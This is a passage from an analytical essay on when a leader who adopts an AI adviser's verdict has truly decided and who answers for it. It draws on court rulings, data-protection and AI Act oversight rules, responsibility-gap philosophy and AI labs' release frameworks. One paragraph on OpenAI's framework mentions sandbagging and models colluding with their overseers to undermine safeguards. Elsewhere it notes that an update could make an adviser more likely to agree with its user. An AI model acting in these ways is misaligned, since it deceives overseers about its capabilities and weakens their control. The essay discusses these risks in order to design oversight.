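In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of three Federal Court judges held that the tax office had not made a decision to waive the interest. They reasoned that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. The letter was an outward act, but the official had never concluded that the interest should be waived. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal concept of a decision had to adapt to automated decisions made without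 human thought, and that officials should not be able to disown a decision by saying that what they sent differed from what they thought.

The executive easily passes the majority's test. If she reads "delay six weeks" and resolves to delay, she has reached a conclusion and will express it to the launch team, even though she has weighed nothing. A company would fail the test only if its software sent the instruction before anyone had thought about it. Kerr's worry is more useful to the people a decision affects, because the finding that nobody had decided protected the tax office, and the man who had relied on its letter had to pay.

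### A score that was already a decision

German banks often ask a company called SCHUFA how likely an applicant is to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to one woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA how it had worked out her score. It gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

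EU data-protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". According to Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, a bank employee made the final decision in that case. Many companies had assumed that having such an employee kept them outside the rule. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases".

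The judges were also worried that nobody could explain the refusal. If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its method, and the bank could not explain a method it did not know. An executive who adopts a bare verdict leaves the people it affects in much the same position, and the adviser's maker can say that it only gave advice.

Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) welcomes the ruling but points out that SCHUFA may not know in advance whether its score will count as a decision. The same score can be a decision at a bank that follows it automatically and only information at a bank that weighs it with other factors. This is a real difficulty for SCHUFA, but how advice is used is the right test of whether a leader has decided, because the answer should depend on what she does with the advice and not on what the organisation calls it.

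### Meaningful human involvement

Britain's version of the rule changed on 5 February 2026. According to Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, a more permissive system with safeguards replaced a general ban with narrow exceptions. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. A bank may often use such decisions, but it must tell people about the decisions, let them state their case and contest the result, and provide a human who can intervene.

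The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, published draft guidance on 31 March. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists five things the human should do or have:

1. review the decision at a point where the review can actually affect the outcome;
2. be able to influence the outcome;
3. have the discretion and authority to change it;
4. have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
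5. take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these tests for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because some people would then receive decisions that no human had looked at. A human has to be involved before the organisation applies the decision, and designing the system or feeding it data doesn't count. The organisation should keep a record of what the human did.

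In one of the draft's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late. A manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement even though the manager did what the flag suggested, so a reviewer can evidently meet that standard while agreeing with the system.

The ICO still called this guidance a draft in June 2026, after the consultation had closed, and planned to draw on it for a statutory code. Organisations don't yet apply the idea consistently, according to the ICO's May 2026 draft impact assessment.

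Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. An amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

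### What carries over to a release

None of these rules covers how a chief executive should decide when to release a model. The data-protection rules protect individuals from decisions about them, such as a refused loan, but a release may harm thousands of people without being a decision about any of them. The British cases on ministers bind public bodies, and Hughes said the stockyard order was "widely different from ordinary executive action". The closest British rule for a company is probably the directors' duty to exercise independent judgment under the Companies Act 2006, but the Act does not specify how much they must read to do so.

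Some of the tests still suit her. She should understand the main evidence, as Hughes required, but she may let others sift it. She needs to see the verdict while she can still change the outcome, so approval an hour after the launch team has begun publishing would not count. She can give an adviser's opinion great weight without making it final. The ICO's demand for a review every time suits the handful of large decisions she makes each year better than the thousands of small ones her company makes. For those, the Ealing approach of setting a rule and checking it now and then is more sensible.

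The 1938 case was decided on the right to answer the staff's findings, which applies only partly here. The company cannot consult every hospital an attacker might target, and it may have to keep the test results secret. But before the executive decides, she can ask someone who opposes the delay, or the release, to read the adviser's argument and reply to it.

### Ben Green's objection

Rules on human involvement may do harm if people can't do what the rules require. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) after reviewing 41 policies. Some of the policies ban decisions made without a human, some require that the human be free to override the algorithm, and some call for explanations or other measures meant to make the human's role meaningful.

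Green claims that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight. They follow bad recommendations and override good ones, and explanations do not reliably help. He also claims that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt an inaccurate or unfair algorithm and reassure the public that a human makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, attention falls on the person who approved the decision instead of on the officials and vendors who chose the system.

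He would require an agency that wants to use an algorithm to show first that using one is appropriate at all, and to produce evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and decide whether to approve it.

The bail judges discussed earlier, most of whom did worse than the algorithm, support his first claim. The second claim has weaker support because Green's review covers only the content of the policies. It cannot show that agencies would have rejected the flawed systems if they had been unable to cite human oversight. Some might have bought the same systems and used them without it.

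The best reply to Green is that the human is there for more than accuracy. Someone with authority can listen to a person the system has misjudged, give reasons that the person can dispute, and stop the system when it is plainly malfunctioning, even if she is worse at predicting who will reoffend. A leader also has to set the value weights, which no test of predictive accuracy measures. And some people do improve on the machine, as the best of the judges did. These are good reasons to have a human, but neither they nor Green's proposal support an organisation that names one and never checks whether she can do the job.

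His objection applies well to the release case. A company could truthfully assure regulators that its chief executive personally approves every launch, but the regulators would learn very little from this if she has only twenty minutes and a one-line verdict.

### A working test

The cases and Green's objection suggest five requirements for a leader who adopts a verdict and wants to call the decision her own.

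| Requirement | Question to ask about the executive |
|---|---|
| Authority | Could she have chosen another option, and would the launch team have carried it out? |
| Time | Did she have long enough to weigh the verdict before it took effect? |
| Information | Did she see the facts it depends on, and the best case against it? |
| Reasons | Can she explain, without citing the adviser, why this option beats the next best one? |
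| Departures | Is there evidence that she would reject a verdict she had good reason to reject? |

The first four apply to each large decision. The last is about her conduct over time, because a single agreement shows nothing.

An executive's reasons are the hardest thing to fake in conversation, though they are the easiest to fake on paper. She can borrow the adviser's reasons, and should if they are good, but she has to be able to say how bad she thinks an attack would be compared with a delay. It also helps to ask what would have changed her mind. She has weighed the decision if she can give an answer like "if the safeguards team had told me they could only halve the risk", and she probably hasn't if she has no answer.

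A bare "delay six weeks" almost always fails this test because it gives the leader too little information. The conditional verdict described earlier can pass in a few minutes if she compares its weights with her own and checks the fact that would reverse it.

### Two leaders who never depart from the AI

Clara runs a company whose AI adviser has recommended what to do in twenty large decisions. Each time, she read the evidence and wrote down what she would do and why before looking at the verdict. Her choice matched the verdict all twenty times. On the record alone, she looks like the bank employee who refused every applicant with a poor score.

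She is nothing like him, and the numbers show how little her record of agreement means. Suppose the adviser is wrong in 5% of cases, and that Clara would catch every one of its errors and never reject a correct verdict. The chance that she would still agree with it twenty times in a row is:

0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 36%

Over 100 decisions, the chance of seeing no departures falls to about 0.6%. A lack of departures is therefore strong evidence that a bank handling thousands of loans isn't judging independently, but weak evidence of the same for a chief executive, who makes far fewer decisions. A board that demanded a few departures a year as proof of independence would only push Clara to reject good advice.

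Clara has made all twenty decisions. If she now concluded that her own reading adds nothing and started approving verdicts unread, she would be deferring, and her only decision would be the policy of following the adviser. That policy is defensible for supplier contracts, where she can set the weights in advance and check the results every quarter. It is much harder to defend for releases, where she and the AI may have agreed because they made the same mistakes, and later results would rarely reveal this.

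Dan's twenty decisions also match the adviser's verdicts. He reads the verdict first, then all four pages and the appendices, and often spends two hours on them before he signs. He has authority, time and information, and he can recite the adviser's reasons. But he is deciding only if something in those pages could have led him to choose differently, and we can't tell that from his signature.

Dan's board could run a drill to find out whether he would catch bad verdicts. Airports test their security staff this way, by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage. The board would give Dan a set of invented cases, some with sound verdicts and ten with bad ones. If he spots at least a third of bad verdicts on average, the chance that he misses all ten is (2/3)<sup>10</sup>, or under 2%. With an adviser that is wrong in 15% of cases, the board would have to watch about 80 real decisions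 to learn as much.

The choice of bad verdicts matters, because a person can weigh a decision carefully and still get it wrong. If the errors are so subtle that an expert would miss them, the drill measures Dan's skill rather than whether he weighed the decision. It should include verdicts that are wrong by his own standards. For example, he might have told the board that he counts an attack as 50 times as bad as a delay, and then receive the advice "release today" with a forecast of 3% and a statement that it counts an attack as only 20 times as bad. If he signs after reading this for two hours, his approval is a formality.

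## Who answers for an adopted verdict

Suppose Dan signs off on "release today" as a formality, and a month later someone uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital, the shareholders and the government will all ask who is responsible, but they may mean different things by "responsible".

They may mean *causal responsibility*, which belongs to everyone whose actions helped cause the harm, including the attacker, Dan and the engineers who tested the model. They may mean *legal liability*, which is what a court can make someone pay or suffer. A company can be liable for an employee's mistake even if its managers behaved well. Or they may mean *blame*, the judgment that someone acted badly, which people often make before they know the facts.

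In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined *accountability* as a relationship between an *actor*, who must explain and justify his conduct, and a *forum*, which can question him and pass judgment. The actor may then face consequences. The forum might be a board, a court or a committee of MPs. An executive who explains her decisions on a podcast is not accountable to the host, who can do nothing about her answers. On this definition, leaders are also accountable for decisions that turn out well.

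An AI adviser can meet only part of the definition. It will answer questions about its verdict for as long as anyone likes, though its answers may not describe how it reached the verdict. But it has no job, savings or reputation to lose. If the company stops using it, the supplier bears the cost. So a person or an organisation has to answer for the verdict.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does. He reasoned that we hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control. The maker of an ordinary machine can foresee what it will do, but a machine that learns changes its own behaviour, and neither its maker nor its user can reliably predict the result. Matthias concluded that it would be unfair to hold either of them responsible, and that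 society must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harms they cause.

Matthias was mainly concerned with machines that act without anyone approving each action. An adviser's verdict harms nobody until a leader adopts it, which closes much of the responsibility gap. Dan could not predict what the adviser would recommend, but he could read the recommendation before he signed, and he knew it might be wrong. If someone brings a strange dog to a playground and it bites a child, we blame her even though she couldn't have foreseen which child it would bite.

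Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argues that people hold each other responsible in several ways, not all of which depend on control over the outcome. We can ask Dan to explain himself, to help the hospital and to change how he makes decisions, even if we conclude that he could not have prevented the attack.

These replies don't resolve one version of the problem. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguish several gaps, including one in public accountability, where officials cannot explain a decision because they don't understand what the system contributed. Everyone agrees that Dan owes an explanation, but he can't give one if all he received was the words "release today".

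Some leaders might welcome a responsibility gap. John Danaher argued in 2022 that such a gap can be good when every option wrongs somebody, because handing the choice to a machine spares people some of the guilt. An executive who has to choose between her customers and a hospital's patients would be relieved to hand it over. But the patients would benefit only if the machine also made a better choice than she would.

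### Many hands and the nearest human

Large organisations had trouble locating responsibility long before AI. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands* in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson rejected holding only the person at the top responsible, since that excuses subordinates who shaped the decision. He also rejected blaming the institution as a whole, which can excuse everybody. He wanted to judge individuals by what they contributed and knew.

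In the release case, this means asking who reported the borderline test result, who chose the adviser and wrote its instructions, and who told the executive that the safeguards were ready. An AI adviser can make these questions harder to answer by reducing the number of people involved. If it writes a risk analysis that used to take five analysts, an inquiry has five fewer witnesses who can say what they doubted at the time.

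Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, described a different danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, Elish argued, the nearest human absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, even if that person had little control over the system. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots, who suddenly had to fly by hand, stalled the aircraft. Public discussion focused more on their errors than on a design that left them to take over at the worst moment.

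The same issue reached court after one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona in 2018. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety culture and noted that the car's built-in emergency braking did not work while Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She is an imperfect example of a crumple zone, because she could have watched the road.

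A chief executive fits the description even less well, because she chose the adviser, can demand the test reports, and can cancel the release. If she is blamed for a verdict she adopted, the blame falls on someone with real control. The people at risk of becoming a crumple zone are more junior, such as an engineer who signed a form saying the adviser's inputs were complete.

### Twenty minutes on a merger

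The best-known legal case about leaders who accepted a verdict too quickly is *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1985. Jerome Van Gorkom was chairman and chief executive of Trans Union, a Chicago company that leased railway cars. In September 1980 he negotiated its sale to the financier Jay Pritzker for $55 a share, about $17 above the market price. He gave the directors a day's notice of a Saturday meeting, where he presented the deal in twenty minutes. The merger agreement arrived too late for them to study, and they had no written valuation of the company. They approved the sale after about two hours. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party he was hosting, though neither he nor any other director had read it.

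Under the *business judgment rule*, Delaware's judges normally presume that directors acted on an informed basis and in good faith, and don't second-guess the result. The court held, by three votes to two, that these directors had lost this protection through gross negligence, because they had not gathered all the important information reasonably available to them. They never asked where the $55 price came from. Van Gorkom had proposed it himself, using calculations of what a buyer could borrow and repay. Nobody had worked out what Trans Union was worth, and an offer above the market price did not establish that. The directors also decided in a hurry, with no emergency to justify it.

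The court required the directors to ask enough to understand what they were approving, but not to find the right price or hire an outside expert. The executive who reads "delay six weeks" could likewise usefully ask what the six weeks is based on. It may be how long the safeguards will take, or the longest delay the adviser thought she would accept.

The dissenters thought that experienced directors who knew their company could judge an offer quickly. The legal scholar Daniel Fischel called the ruling "one of the worst decisions in the history of corporate law". Shareholders had also voted heavily for the sale, although the court found that the directors had not told them enough. These are fair points about the price, which may have been good, but they don't explain why nobody asked how Van Gorkom had arrived at it.

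The directors paid very little. Insurance covered about $10 million of the $23.5 million settlement, and Pritzker's side paid nearly all the rest. In 1986 Delaware's legislature let companies change their charters to exempt directors from damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Most large companies adopted the exemption, and in 2022 the legislature extended a narrower version to some senior officers. Directors who approved an AI's verdict as hastily today would probably pay nothing.

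The ruling was meant to make directors ask questions, but it also encouraged many boards to buy another verdict, the *fairness opinion*, a short letter in which an investment bank declares a price fair. The bank often earns much of its fee only if the deal goes through. Although the court had said that the law did not require such letters, they gave directors something to show a judge.

The directors in Van Gorkom owed their duty to the company and its shareholders, so a hospital that suffers an attack could not sue under this rule, however little the executive had read. It would need another law or forum.

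### Whether an AI can be the expert

Under section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law, a director is "fully protected" when relying in good faith on the company's records, on reports from its officers and employees, or on advice from anyone else, if the director reasonably believes the subject is within that person's expert competence. The company must have chosen that person with reasonable care.

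Trans Union's directors claimed this protection and lost. The court accepted that a report could be oral, but found that Van Gorkom's talk did not qualify because he did not know the terms of the agreement he was describing. It held that the statute protects "good faith, not blind, reliance".

The wording fits an AI adviser poorly, because Delaware's general definition of a "person" covers individuals, companies and similar bodies, but not software. An officer could get around this by presenting the AI's analysis as her own report, so that the directors would be relying on her. The supplier could also count as the expert, since it is a company and therefore a person. A lawyer might even argue that the AI's output is a company record, but that reading would protect directors who relied on anything the company had saved.

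Each of these arguments still has to meet the other conditions. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a case about a Disney executive's pay, the Delaware Supreme Court said shareholders can defeat a claim of reliance on an expert on several grounds, such as showing that the directors did not rely on the expert, that they could not reasonably have thought the matter was within the expert's competence, or that they missed something so obvious that no expert's advice could excuse it. The second ground would be a serious problem for a verdict on a release. A board can point to an adviser's record on forecasts, but nobody has a record on release decisions. Deciding how much weight to give an attack on strangers also does not seem to be a matter of expert competence.

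The statute protects board members. A chief executive who also sits on the board can rely on it when she votes there, but the statute does not mention her decisions as chief executive.

### Trump, Grok and the missing record

A forum cannot judge how far a leader relied on an AI unless it knows what he asked and what the AI answered. In late 2026 American politicians were arguing over this. Cortellessa (2026), in *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*, cites an official who was in the room and said that President Trump spent hours in the Oval Office in December 2025 questioning Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. Musk was there too. One question was how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok reportedly replied that Maduro was a deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would probably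 celebrate. American forces captured him in January 2026.

The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* notes that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. Tension with Venezuela was already high, and the United States had begun a maritime blockade, according to IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats After Report He Asked AI How Venezuelans* (2026). The reported answer was also a forecast, not a verdict. It seems to have been right, since large crowds celebrated, but that does not show the operation was wise or lawful.

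Two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to Trump on 28 October to ask whether he had been taking Grok's advice on official business (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026). They complain that he consulted it, "but not Congress", about Venezuela, and they claim that all official prompts and answers belong to the United States under the Presidential Records Act, a 1978 law passed after Watergate. They also warn that a chatbot's owner can adjust its answers, and that Musk has large business interests in China, an ally of Maduro. The letter is openly partisan, and they sent it six days before the midterm elections.

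Their practical questions would interest any forum. MeriTalk reports that they asked whether suppliers can keep the White House's prompts or train models on them, and whether anyone logs how staff use chatbots. They wanted a closed-door briefing by 11 November but, as members of the minority, could not compel one.

The White House replied that it keeps all the records the law requires. This reassured few critics, because the Justice Department issued an opinion in April that the law, the Presidential Records Act, is unconstitutional. In May Judge John Bates found the Act "likely constitutional" and ordered most White House staff to obey it, but his order does not cover Trump or Vice President Vance, according to CBS News' *Judge orders White House staff to comply with presidential records law*. IBTimes UK's *Is the Presidential Records Act Unconstitutional?* adds that staff must keep whatever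 the president passes on to them. So the order would not cover a chat that Trump typed himself and showed to no aide, even if the Act does.

The government has appealed. KJZZ's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) reports one of its arguments, that keeping records could stop advisers from speaking honestly to the president. This is a serious argument about human advisers, but it has less force for a chatbot, which has no career to protect. Still, a president might ask a chatbot fewer candid questions if he expected historians to read them. *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* (Foretek, 2026) reports that at the hearing on 16 October the judges pressed the government's lawyer to say where a president's power over his papers would end.

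There appears to be no public report that the White House gave the briefing or expressly refused it. A week after the deadline, its counsel, Will Scharf, answered a wider set of letters from Democrats, who had just won control of both chambers. He wrote that officials did not need to honour the requests because Democrats would not hold power until January (Gooding, *White House Rebuffs Robert Garcia, Democrats’ Demands for Trump Circle Oversight*). His reply covered requests to preserve documents as well as to hand them over, according to CNN's *Democrats send letters to dozens of Trump officials and allies* (2026). Democrats gain the power to issue subpoenas when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*), but that will help only if the chats still exist.

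Even a complete transcript could not show whether Grok's answer changed Trump's mind. Investigators would also need to know what he thought beforehand. A leader who writes down her view before asking the AI creates that evidence. She should also record the exact question, the answer and the model version, because nobody can reliably reproduce the answer later by asking a newer model.

### Who decides at the AI companies

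AI companies have written down who decides whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could cause *severe harm*, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Version 2 dates from April 2025, and the company still called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

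Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence. It can recommend releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening the safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions and can stop a release. When Delaware's attorney general agreed in October 2025 not to oppose OpenAI's corporate restructuring, one of her conditions was that the committee could do this even if the company's own risk thresholds permitted the release.

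Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a *responsible scaling officer* received a report on what the model could do and decided whether to go ahead. Before proceeding, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic has since replaced that version.

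| | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Anthropic, version of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the advice | Safety Advisory Group, which recommends | Staff who write the capability report, with feedback from other experts |
| Who decides | Leadership | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer |
| Who can reverse the decision | A committee of the board can halt a release | The policy only required them to inform the board and the Trust, though a board can normally overrule its chief executive |

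In both arrangements, the advice goes to people who may reject it, and a second body learns of the decision. Neither description covers analysis written by an AI. If a Safety Advisory Group adopted an AI's summary without reading it, and leaders then adopted the group's recommendation without reading that, the company would still have followed the procedure.

OpenAI's framework lists related dangers among the abilities the company is studying, including *sandbagging*, where a model performs differently in a safety test than it would in use, and undermining safeguards, for example by colluding with the models that oversee it. A company that takes these possibilities seriously has good reason to record which model wrote each part of a release report, and to keep a model from writing the case for its own release.

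The framework also leaves a large value judgment to the leadership. OpenAI may release a highly capable model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Tests can measure how often the safeguards fail, but someone still has to decide what is sufficient and should be able to explain that choice to the board.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, adds some outside scrutiny. Its signatories agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. In Bovens's terms, an auditor can question the company and pass judgment, but someone else has to impose the consequences. It is unclear whether the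 auditors must examine advice that an AI gave to executives. They could learn a lot by asking to see everything the chief executive read before approving a particular release.

### The leader, the supplier and the person who vouches

The simplest rule is that the leader alone answers for a verdict she adopts. Everyone then knows whom to question, and she has a strong reason to check the advice. But she can't find some faults by checking. If an update has made the adviser more likely to agree with her, she has little chance of noticing, while the supplier could find out in an afternoon. The supplier has less reason to look if only the leader is held responsible.

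The supplier could also answer for the verdict, and this need not excuse the leader. Leaders sometimes resist the idea for fear that it would, and critics share that fear, but responsibility, in the philosopher Robert Nozick's phrase, is not "a bucket in which less remains when some is apportioned out". The supplier can answer for what it controls, such as testing the adviser for slanted answers, announcing updates and making honest claims about its record, but it can't sensibly answer for how much the leader thinks an attack matters.

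Current law offers only limited help. Suppliers commonly use contracts to disclaim responsibility for decisions based on their systems. The EU's new product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, but it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would do little for a company that lost its market after a needless delay. In the release case, the supplier may be the executive's own company, so sharing responsibility with the supplier would add no other party.

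A third possibility is that a named person vouches for the AI's advice before it reaches the leader, much as Lerch's staff officer staked his reputation on each paper. Some governments already expect something similar of their staff. Ireland's enterprise minister, Peter Burke, told parliament that officials in his department who use AI remain "100 per cent responsible for all outputs" and must make their own value judgments, The Irish Times reports.

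A person can put their name to a document without checking it. Raskin and Garcia's letter cites a CNN report about an intelligence document that alleged a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military was preparing to intercept the ship when officials discovered that the document's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

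Vouching can also create one of Elish's crumple zones. A chief of staff who has ten minutes to certify a forty-page analysis, and who would lose her job for holding it up, shields everyone but herself from blame. She should be able to refuse without penalty. If she does vouch, she should say exactly what she is vouching for, such as "I compared every figure with the test reports, and I could not check the forecast of 3%," so that the board can hold her to it. Nobody in her position could support a general claim that the advice is sound.

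These arrangements work best together. The leader answers for adopting the verdict and for the value weights behind it, the person who vouches for it answers for the checks she claims to have made, and the supplier answers for faults in the system that neither of them could have found.

### Punishing only the overrides

Suppose a company holds its leaders liable when they override the AI and are wrong, but not when they adopt a wrong verdict. This may sound fair, since a leader who rejects expert advice seems to take on the risk herself.

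The earlier break-even rule shows what it would do to her choices. Let *c* again be the cost of a mistaken override and *m* the cost of mistakenly adopting a verdict. Now add a personal penalty *P* for a mistaken override and *Q* for a mistaken adoption, in the same units. A leader who cares about both the real losses and her own penalties will override only when the chance *e* that the verdict is wrong satisfies:

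*e* > (*c* + *P*) / (*c* + *m* + *P* + *Q*)

Suppose the adviser says "release" to the leader who counts an attack as 50 times as bad as a six-week delay. As before, *c* is 1 and *m* is 49.

| Rule | *P* | *Q* | She overrides "release" when the chance of an attack is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personal penalty | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| Penalty for mistaken overrides only | 10 | 0 | 18% |
| The same penalty for both mistakes | 10 | 10 | 16% |
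| Penalty equal to half the harm done | 0.5 | 24.5 | 2% |

If she is penalized only for overrides, she will release the model at a 15% chance of an attack, although by her own weights she should delay at anything above 2%. Penalizing both mistakes equally barely helps, because a wrong release does 49 times as much harm as a wrong delay. Penalties in proportion to the harm would not distort her choices, but no executive could pay a penalty on the scale of a serious attack.

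The calculation also assumes that someone can later tell whether a delay was needless, which is usually impossible. If the board punishes every delay that goes against the adviser, her threshold rises to 22%.

Some evidence suggests that people do judge professionals in this lopsided way. In a 2021 experiment, Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked about 2,000 Americans to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When an AI had recommended the standard treatment, the doctor faced less risk of liability for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI had recommended an unusual treatment, rejecting it in favour of standard care gave no similar protection. In a 2025 study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to find against a radiologist who missed an abnormality if an AI had spotted it. The participants read invented cases rather than sitting through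 trials, but doctors who expect such juries have a reason to defer to AI. Albright's bail judges may likewise have followed lenient advice because it shielded them from blame.

Leaders can also face pressure not to defer to AI advisers. Raskin and Garcia attacked Trump for consulting a chatbot, and a minister who expects similar treatment may reject sound advice or hide that she asked for it. Whether liability encourages or discourages deference depends on what the forum judging the leader regards as normal. As more boards use AI advisers, "the AI recommended it" may become an acceptable excuse rather than an embarrassing one, which would increase the pressure to defer.

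A better rule makes the leader answer for how she decided, whether she adopted the verdict or overrode it. *Van Gorkom* already follows this rule. The directors were held liable for approving a proposal they had not examined, and would have been no safer had they rejected a good one in the same way. Under this rule, an executive who weighed the evidence and adopted a verdict that proved wrong would have a good defence, and so would one who overrode a verdict for a reason she could explain. Dan would have no defence even if the release went well, although a board would have to review his decisions before a disaster to discover this.

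Paperwork can unintentionally undermine the rule. New Jersey requires judges to explain a bail decision that goes against the recommendation based on its risk-assessment tool. The explanation is useful, but a tired judge can avoid writing it by agreeing. A company creates the same temptation if it asks its executive for reasons only when she overrides the adviser. For releases and other large decisions, it should also ask her to write a few sentences explaining her reasons when she agrees.
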